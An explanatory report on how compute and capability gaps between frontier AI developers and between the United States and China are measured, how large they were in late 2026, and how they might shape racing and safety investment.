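# Compute and capability gaps between frontier AI developers, and how they shape the race

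## Compute, capability and what a race between AI developers is

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the largest. All five are American-owned, and they compete with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. These developers differ in how much computing power they have and in how good their models are. Researchers disagree on whether such differences make the competition more dangerous or less. The answer matters because governments can widen or narrow the differences, for instance by controlling who may buy advanced chips.

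"Frontier" has more than one definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses computing power instead. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA, 2025). A company can meet this definition and still have a mediocre model. Because the threshold is fixed while the industry advances, the act requires a state department to review its definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

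### Three uses for the same chips

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how regulators might slow a developer down, divides a developer's compute among three uses. The first is inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' questions, write code and do other paid work. The second is capability research, which means training stronger models and running experiments to learn how to train them. The third is safety research, which covers alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing.

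Experiments take more of the research budget than a newcomer might expect. Epoch AI found that the final training run, which produces the released model, accounted for a small share of research spending at all three companies it compared. A frontier developer has many plausible ideas and no one to copy from, so it has to spend money on experiments to find out which ideas work.

Safety research, capability research and serving customers all draw on the same chips, so processor time spent probing a model for dangerous behaviour can't be used to earn money or improve the next model. Capability research is also attractive because AI models can now do a good deal of AI research themselves. A developer that moves chips into capability work today gets a better model, which then helps it build the next one faster.

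### Compute gaps and capability gaps

The compute gap between two developers is the ratio of the computing power available to them. Because chips vary in speed, analysts convert each developer's stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would match it. Ownership is a poor guide to the ratio because some developers rent most of the compute they use, and some capacity is rented out to rivals. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own. The speed of a developer's research depends on the compute left after serving customers, so a company with a huge customer base may have fewer chips for research than a smaller rival with hardly any customers.

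Capability is how well a model performs across tasks. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, or by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person. The capability gap is the distance between two developers' best models, measured in benchmark points or months of progress. The developer with the most capable model is the leader, and any developer behind it is a follower. Two developers are at parity when the gap between them is small enough that either could plausibly take the lead.

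An invented example shows how much the compute gap between developers can differ from the capability gap. Developer A runs 400,000 H100-equivalents and developer B runs 100,000. On a benchmark with a top score of 100, A's best model scores 80 and B's scores 78, a level that A's own models passed one month ago. A therefore has four times B's compute but leads by only two points, or one month, in capability. Developer C also has 400,000 H100-equivalents but has only just switched them on, and its best model scores 50, which A passed eighteen months ago. B could overtake A with its next release, but in two years C might be the harder rival for A to stay ahead of, because it has four times B's compute.

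A and B have a rough real-world counterpart. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says the United States and its allies have a substantial lead in compute, while Chinese models are not far behind. Anthropic is an interested party, since it sells models that compete with the Chinese ones and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports. But Brookings, a research institute in Washington, also says that Chinese models are somewhat behind and that a shortage of chips is holding their makers back.

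A developer's capability is harder to determine than its compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal systems that are more capable than any the public can use. Released models therefore show only the minimum each developer can do, and the true gap between developers could be wider or narrower than published scores suggest.

### What makes the contest a race

AI development differs from industries such as car making and air travel, which also have leaders and followers, because it combines a prize for arriving first with a danger that falls on everyone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds on long-standing economic research into patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to reach it takes the patent. An AI developer that reaches the most powerful models earlier likewise has better odds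 of commercial leadership. But the loser of a patent race loses only what it spent on research, whereas in Gan's account a catastrophe that starts at any one AI developer, such as a loss of human control over an AI system, destroys what all of them stood to gain.

Suppose three equal companies are each deciding whether to skip a month of testing. A company that skips it gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but bears only a third of the extra danger to the three companies, and it does not count the danger to the rest of the world. Each company can reason this way without being reckless by its own standards, but together they go faster than they would if they decided jointly.

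The strength of the pull to race depends on what people believe the winner gains. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy towards China under President Biden rested partly on a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people at nearly all mental work, would gain irreversible dominance. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because, it argues, the word falsely implies a finish line when the competition is an ongoing contest for advantage. A developer can make up a lost month in an ongoing contest, but if victory is final, arriving a month late means losing everything, and almost no precaution seems worth the delay.

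### Why safety can cost speed

Safety investment is the compute, staff and time that a developer gives to making and testing models safe instead of making them more capable. For example, The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training on its latest models while it strengthened safeguards. A rival that kept training during the pause would have gained two weeks. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored work, though this varied a good deal by task.

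*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how competition can lead to what is usually called a race to the bottom. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, and the others feel pressure to do the same or lose their standing. Once they have all cut testing, they hold about the same positions as before, but each spends less on safety than it would have preferred.

There is a good case that the trade-off is less severe than this suggests. Customers do not want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files, so preventing such failures also improves the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long hoped for something similar, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes a "race to the top" in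 which companies compete on safety. But the insurance paper also finds that companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to understand rare catastrophes. This is to be expected, because customers can notice an unreliable product but not a slightly lower risk of disaster. Bengio and colleagues add that many harms from AI fall on third parties, who cannot pressure developers by refusing to buy. So the conflict between speed and safety is sharpest for harms that are rare and very large, or that fall on third parties.

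Slowing down does not by itself make anyone safe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan treats extra time as valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of that research provides. Amodei thinks extra time would help more now than in 2023. He argues that a pause then would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, whereas current models give them much more to study.

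### The company race and the country race

The companies compete for customers and commercial leadership. The United States and China compete for military and economic advantage, and for influence over the rules that others will follow. The same laboratories take part in both contests, so it is easy to confuse the two in an argument.

The most important difference is that companies in one country share a government, which can impose one testing rule on all of them so that none loses ground by complying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond a single country's borders. It also warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. Some official statements are already close to this view. The American defence secretary,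 Pete Hegseth, has written of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes this passage to argue against the whole idea of a race that America must win at any cost.

The two countries may also have different goals. Brookings describes China's national programmes as aimed at using AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government. On that reading, having the best model matters less to Beijing than to Washington. But Chinese companies are still trying to build frontier models, and a government can pursue both aims at once, so this weakens the view that the two countries are in a race but does not refute it.

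In September 2026 the race between companies and the race between countries led to opposite positions on slowing AI development. Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately advancing capability more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of Anthropic's main rivals, backed the call, but President Trump rejected it, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." Amodei's plan treats the two races separately, with limits agreed among companies in democratic countries as one step and an agreement with authoritarian governments as another, harder one. But the races interact, because a rule that slowed every American company equally would leave their ranking much the same while every Chinese company gained on all of them.

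### What the size of the gap might change

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) draw attention to how far the most capable model has advanced beyond what safety research and institutions can handle. The gaps between developers matter for safety mainly because they affect this distance, and there are competing accounts of how they do so.

On one view, a close race makes developers careless. When a rival is a few weeks behind, a developer that delays may lose its lead, so both sides test less. Anthropic makes this argument about the race between the United States and China. It expects that Chinese and American companies at or near parity would feel pressure to release models without prudent checks, and that governments would hesitate to require such checks.

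A related view is that a large lead lets a developer be more cautious. A developer six months ahead can spend three months on safety and still finish first. Unlike the claim about close races, this view holds only if the leader chooses to use its lead that way. It could just as easily use the time to get further ahead or to sell more. Even a willing leader needs to know how large its lead is, which is hard to judge because it cannot see its rivals' unreleased models.

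Another worry is that a developer that is losing may decide that caution guarantees defeat, and gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether pairs of people in a simulated race chose according to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their place in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind led to unsafe choices. If followers behave like this outside the laboratory, a wide gap could ease the pressure on the leader but make the follower more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a developer willing to abandon safety may win the race.

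These accounts lead to different policies. People who fear that evenly matched rivals will be careless will want to widen the gap between the United States and China, for example with export controls. Those who fear what a desperate rival might do if it is behind will see the same controls as a provocation, and may prefer an agreement that slows both sides.

One comparison for such agreements is the nuclear arms race, in which two powers built weapons that endangered everyone and later negotiated limits on them. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, describes Anthropic's idea of a coordinated slowdown as AI arms control. How well the comparison holds depends on observability, or how much outsiders can see of what a rival has, and reversibility, or how far anyone can undo what a rival has built. A government can dismantle a warhead and let inspectors watch,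 but the equivalent for a data centre or an existing model is much less obvious.

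## How large the gaps are in late 2026

### Compute between companies

Most of what outsiders know about the compute gap between companies comes from estimates Epoch AI published in September 2026, which do not yet cover Chinese developers. The table gives the central estimate for each developer in H100-equivalents, with the range Epoch AI thinks is 90% likely to contain the true figure.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
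|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) |
| Meta | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 635,000 (587,000–787,000) |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had roughly equal compute at the end of 2025, and their estimated ranges overlap so much that either could have had more. OpenAI had nearly three times as much as SpaceXAI. All five developers at least tripled their compute during the year, and Anthropic's grew almost sixfold. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in two years, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. When rivals quadruple their compute every year, a developer that starts level with them and adds nothing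 for a year ends up with a quarter as much.

The OpenAI figures are the most reliable because OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this capacity by assuming that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year. This gave 1.74 million chips at the end of 2025. As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill by the hourly price of renting a chip, which gave a similar figure of 1.64 million.

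The Anthropic estimate is weaker because it starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a motive to make its rival look small. The memo puts Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips, since many are Amazon's and Google's own designs.

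Google owned far more compute at the end of 2025 than DeepMind used. It had about five million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at around a quarter of the world total. That is almost three times what OpenAI used. But Epoch AI estimates that only 69% of those chips, or about 3.4 million, were installed and running. Half of these served Google's cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's own models for business customers. Epoch AI attributes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half to DeepMind, which comes to 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million. Both shares involve a good deal of guesswork, which is why DeepMind's range is so wide. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so a ranking by ownership would put Google far ahead and those two near the bottom.

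The ranking has probably changed during 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, roughly triple its 2025 spending. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby. SpaceX was expanding so fast that its own AI laboratory still had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, although Google was due to rent about 280,000 from October.

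### Compute between countries

The compute gap between the United States and China is much larger than the gaps among the American companies, but it is harder to estimate. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China.

Other estimates imply a smaller ratio. Epoch AI estimates that companies worldwide had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, cites Epoch's estimate that more than 70% of global AI compute is in the United States, which would be at least 14 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million, based on both chip supply and demand. These figures give a ratio of between 5 and 6 to 1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*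 (2025), an earlier survey of more than 500 large computing clusters, found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China, or 5 to 1.

Some of the difference could come from timing, since Parrack wrote in October 2026 and the American share has been growing. Counting methods also matter. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate of what Chinese companies own, whereas ChinaTalk includes them. Crediting American companies with the data centres they run abroad would also raise the ratio. Nine to one is therefore best read as the high end of a range that starts at about five to one.

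The uncertainty matters for policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, has proposed a rule that would cap China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. If America already has nine times as much compute as China, the cap would hold China roughly where it is. If America has only five times as much, China is at twice the cap.

National totals are also a poor guide to any one laboratory's compute, because many companies share them. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. But H100-equivalents measure only how many operations a chip can perform per second, not its memory or its connections to other chips. ChinaTalk judges Huawei's Ascend 910C slightly worse for training than the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. China may therefore be further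 behind in compute for training frontier models than H100-equivalents suggest.

Individual sites differ even more than the national totals. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated in November 2026 that the campus held 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI based its estimate on satellite images of the cooling equipment, which indicate how much power the chips can use. Chips, rather than electricity, limit the site. Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese data centre would have only 40% of the compute of an American one with the same power supply. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028,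 about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

### One scale for capability

A benchmark no longer separates the best models once they all score near 100%, so no single benchmark stays useful for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, likens the index's method to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

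Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three together from published results, then sets the scale so that two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have capabilities of 130 and 150 respectively.

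The same lead can look larger on one benchmark than on another. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model whose capability rises from 145 to 150 should improve its score from 48% to 72%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the same rise should improve its score only from 49% to 59%.

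Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later that month. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever new results come in, so scores shift a little. Its page *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists the best score as 173 and the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as 156. That model dates from February, and Google has since released Gemini 4, so the 17-point difference doesn't show how far behind Google is now.

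Another index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, combines a different set of tests and gives a better idea of Google's position. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led that index until November, when Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The order of the three companies also changes from task to task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that on FrontierSWE, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks, Gemini scored 53.9%, Fable 51.4% and Astra 41.4%.

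A high score also does not mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### How many months behind

A follower's lag is the number of months since the leader's models first matched the follower's best model. Researchers most often measure it for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, rather than closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, their lag is a rough guide to the capability gap between the United States and China.

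In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Part of the lag attributed to China may therefore be a difference between open and closed models, since American open-weight developers are further behind than Chinese ones.

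Points and months can give different impressions of the same gap. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 open-weight models were on average 8 points, or four months, behind on its index. It also calculates that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures are consistent if the leaders had recently sped up. When leaders gain points faster, a follower that stays four months behind trails by more points, so converting points into months at the long-run average overstates the lag.

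The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. This is probably because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make published gaps too small. The three-month figure is therefore more likely too low than too high.

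The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Earlier in the year, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested older Chinese models and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, The Decoder reports. The two results overlap, so they do not show that the gap has started to widen again. They suggest that a country can be three months behind in general but six months behind in a field that matters to its armed forces and intelligence services.

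### Models that outsiders cannot test

None of these comparisons covers the companies' unreleased models. Shortly before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report on how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points out that the report's estimate was for an internal model newer than the one Anthropic was about to release. Anthropic had a better model than the one that set the record on the ECI, though Mowshowitz considers the two fairly close in capability.

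Companies also restrict some models and abandon others. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. During testing, the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model in September over safety concerns.

Published lags based on release dates are wrong when one developer holds back finished models longer than the other. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese developer finishes an equally good model in July and releases it at once. The release dates are three months apart, but the true lag is six months. If the Chinese developer had also waited three months, the release dates would give the correct lag, and if it had waited longer, they would overstate it. Nobody outside the companies knows how long each one typically waits, so a published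 lag of a few months could easily be off by just as many months.

### Large compute gaps, small capability gaps

Compute gaps are easier to compare with capability gaps when both are expressed in months. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and at that pace a 9-to-1 advantage equals two years of growth. A rival that quadrupled its compute each year, as OpenAI has done, would still need about eleven months to make up the 3.5-to-1 advantage of a single American laboratory. Yet the best Chinese models are only three to seven months behind on most of the measures above, and about ten on the least favourable. These gaps are smaller than we would expect if compute alone determined capability.

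Among the American companies, capability also doesn't closely follow compute. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI laboratory had almost a million H100-equivalents. That was not far below Anthropic's estimated total, and the ranges of the estimates overlap, so Meta may have had more. Yet five months later, Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Anthropic probably had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but it set the ECI record in November 2026. Anthropic's rapid expansion in between may partly explain the record, though OpenAI was also expanding quickly. SpaceX built the largest data centre in the world, but its models trail those of Anthropic and Google, which both rent data-centre capacity from it.

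## How a compute lead becomes a capability lead, and how it is lost

A developer can turn extra compute into a better model by training a larger one, running more experiments, or running more AI systems that do research.

Training a larger model is the most direct way to turn a compute lead into a capability lead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured this effect across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, a tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Even a large compute gap can therefore look modest on a benchmark. A model that scored 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute, and about 61% with 3.5 times.

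With twice the chips for experiments, a developer can test twice as many ideas in a week, or test them on models closer in size to the one it plans to release. But researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, so they learn less from the extra experiments, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

AI systems that do research run into similar limits. A developer with more chips can run more copies, but a thousand copies working in parallel will duplicate some of each other's work and still have to wait for experiments to finish.

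### The research elasticity

Because of these limits, doubling compute usually less than doubles the speed of research. A simple formula expresses this:

research speed ratio = (compute ratio)^(research elasticity)

The compute ratio here compares the compute each developer has left for research after serving customers. The research elasticity is an exponent, normally between 0 and 1. At 0, extra compute makes no difference to research speed, and at 1, doubling compute doubles the speed. At 0.5, the speed ratio is the square root of the compute ratio.

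Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory, with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same answer, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87.

To convert a speed ratio into months, suppose two developers start level and the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the leader works 1.87 times as fast, it covers the follower's first year of progress in 6.4 months, so at the end of that year the follower reaches a point the leader passed 5.6 months earlier. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

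| Research elasticity | Leader's speed with 3.5 times the compute | Follower's lag after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 3.8 months |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 5.6 months |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 7.6 months |

The lag keeps growing for as long as the compute ratio lasts. With an elasticity of 0.5, the lag reaches about eleven months after two years.

The figure of 0.5 is an assumption. Gan also uses it and lists it among the values the paper assumes rather than estimates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the stronger assumption that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits progress, partly to keep the calculation simple.

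The most relevant evidence comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though it concerns a different number, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace compute with researchers' labour. A high value means that researchers can make up for missing chips, and zero means that extra researchers are useless without extra chips. The paper gives two very different estimates, 2.58 and −0.10, the second of which is within statistical error of zero.

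The estimates differ because they price research differently. Wages made up a falling share of what AI companies spent on research. If companies are buying raw computing power, which became cheaper relative to wages, they seem to have been replacing people with chips. But if they are buying experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, the price rose faster than wages because the best models kept growing. In that case, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, so they probably can't do without it.

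Results from small models do not always carry over to large ones, so the need to run experiments near the frontier is probably a real limit. In that case the elasticity would be well above 0.5 for a developer with plenty of researchers and too few chips, and lower for one with more chips than its researchers can use. If small experiments reliably predicted how large models behave, raw computing power would be the right measure, and a follower with few chips but good researchers could nearly keep up.

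### When AI does the research

Automation should raise the research elasticity. While people do the research, extra chips only allow more experiments and larger training runs. Once AI systems do it, extra chips can also run more AI researchers. Forecasting models like the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore treat compute for experiments and compute for automation as separate inputs. Suppose experiments alone give an elasticity of 0.5 and additional AI researchers add 0.25. A 3.5-fold compute lead would then make research 2.6 times as fast, instead of 1.9 times.

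A leader also benefits from having better AI researchers as well as more of them. In Gan's model of AI progress, the pace of research is the developer's research compute, raised to the elasticity, multiplied by the productivity of its current model. Productivity rises tenfold between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader whose model is one-tenth of this scale ahead of its rival's would get about 1.26 times as much research from the same chips. If it also had 3.5 times the compute, its research would be 2.4 times as fast.

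Developers' own figures suggest that automation is well under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic also gives each new model the same test of speeding up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program run three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

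These numbers overstate how much faster research has become. Anthropic found that its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this overstates the gain, since more code is not the same as more progress. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The speed-up test has a fixed goal, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose one, which is much of the difficulty in research.

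By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No area that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that more than 30,000 AI agents were working at the company at any one time. A rival with 3.5 times fewer chips could run fewer than 9,000 equally demanding agents.

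People still limit how much all this labour achieves. Anthropic found that its staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process cap its overall speed. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast and people do the other 10% at their old pace, the whole job goes only about five times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could make it at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this limit into a model of AI research by treating tasks as complements, so that too little work on one task holds back the rest. In this model, better AI gets more research out of each chip and leaves fewer tasks that only people can do.

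As those tasks disappear, compute becomes the main constraint. Anthropic expects that under full automation the pace of progress would depend entirely on the supply of compute and how efficiently AI systems use it. IFP, an American policy institute, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying that their companies were close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic's figures for August were well short of full automation but rising quickly.

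### A model of when gaps widen

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, models when an early lead in AI grows and when it fades. The leader and follower are economic blocs, such as the United States and China, rather than companies. Sytsma tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it. In the model, these gaps and differences in other capital determine the gap in income.

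Each gap can widen the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wide use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Better AI and wider use both raise income, which pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use. But followers imitate the leader's technology, and markets for AI become saturated. A gap widens when the reinforcing effects outweigh imitation and saturation.

When hardware is plentiful and any temporary head start has ended, two equations describe the outcome:

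yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

The technology and deployment gaps are each measured as the logarithm of the ratio of leader to follower. The numbers a and d are each negative if the corresponding gap would shrink on its own. b measures how much deployment improves the technology, and c measures how much improving the technology increases deployment. Both gaps close if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c.

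In one of Sytsma's examples, AI progress stalls. Both gaps shrink at a rate of 25% a year when left alone, so a and d are both 0.25, while b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. The follower catches up because a × d is 0.0625, which is greater than b × c, at 0.005. In another example, the gaps shrink at 20% a year when left alone, but b and c are both 0.9. Here a × d is 0.04 and b × c is 0.81, so the lead grows even though rivals copy the technology and no AI is improving itself.

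A hardware shortage changes this. It slows the leader at first, because the leader can't deploy AI without the chips to run it. But if the leader invests enough of its extra income in chips and data centres, its hardware lead grows, and the poorer follower can't afford to match it.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of a 20-year period, giving the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months. The gap eventually closed in about 20% of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected how often the gap closed. Of the simulations that reached the hundredfold gap, 96% included self-reinforcing AI progress, meaning that a lead in technology directly sped up its own growth. These took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Reinvestment in hardware produced nearly all the other hundredfold gaps.

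These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The number a varied evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so more than 60% of the simulations had self-reinforcing progress from the start. With plentiful hardware, all of those must diverge. Sytsma acknowledges that the ranges for b and c have no empirical basis. Even the fastest imitation Sytsma allowed would take about 2.3 years to halve a technology gap, whereas knowledge about frontier AI models seems to spread faster. The simulations also leave out accidents and loss of control, and treat AI as a perfect substitute for human workers.

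The model is more useful for showing which conditions matter. Sytsma also simulated a follower that restricts the leader's access to advanced compute and slows its hardware growth once the leader's income is five times the follower's. Medium-strength measures prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 6% of the cases with it. A follower that expects AI research to become automated therefore has reason to act early.

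### How leads leak

A follower does not have to repeat all of the leader's research, because some of what the leader learns becomes public and followers can obtain some of the rest.

Published ideas help every developer. Mertens and colleagues estimate that between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress in methods cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5. At that rate, a developer with 3.5 times less training compute than the leader could match the leader's current model in about a year without buying any chips, or sooner if it bought more.

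Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper chips and better methods don't necessarily end the leader's advantage. Less money is needed to reach a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a fixed budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, and this helps the leader too.

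Suppose a leader spends $400 million on training, a follower spends $100 million, and efficiency then improves fourfold. The follower can now train the model that previously only the leader could afford. The leader, still spending $400 million, can train a model that would previously have cost $1.6 billion. Dangerous capabilities are therefore likely to appear first at the developers that spend the most on compute, then spread to others.

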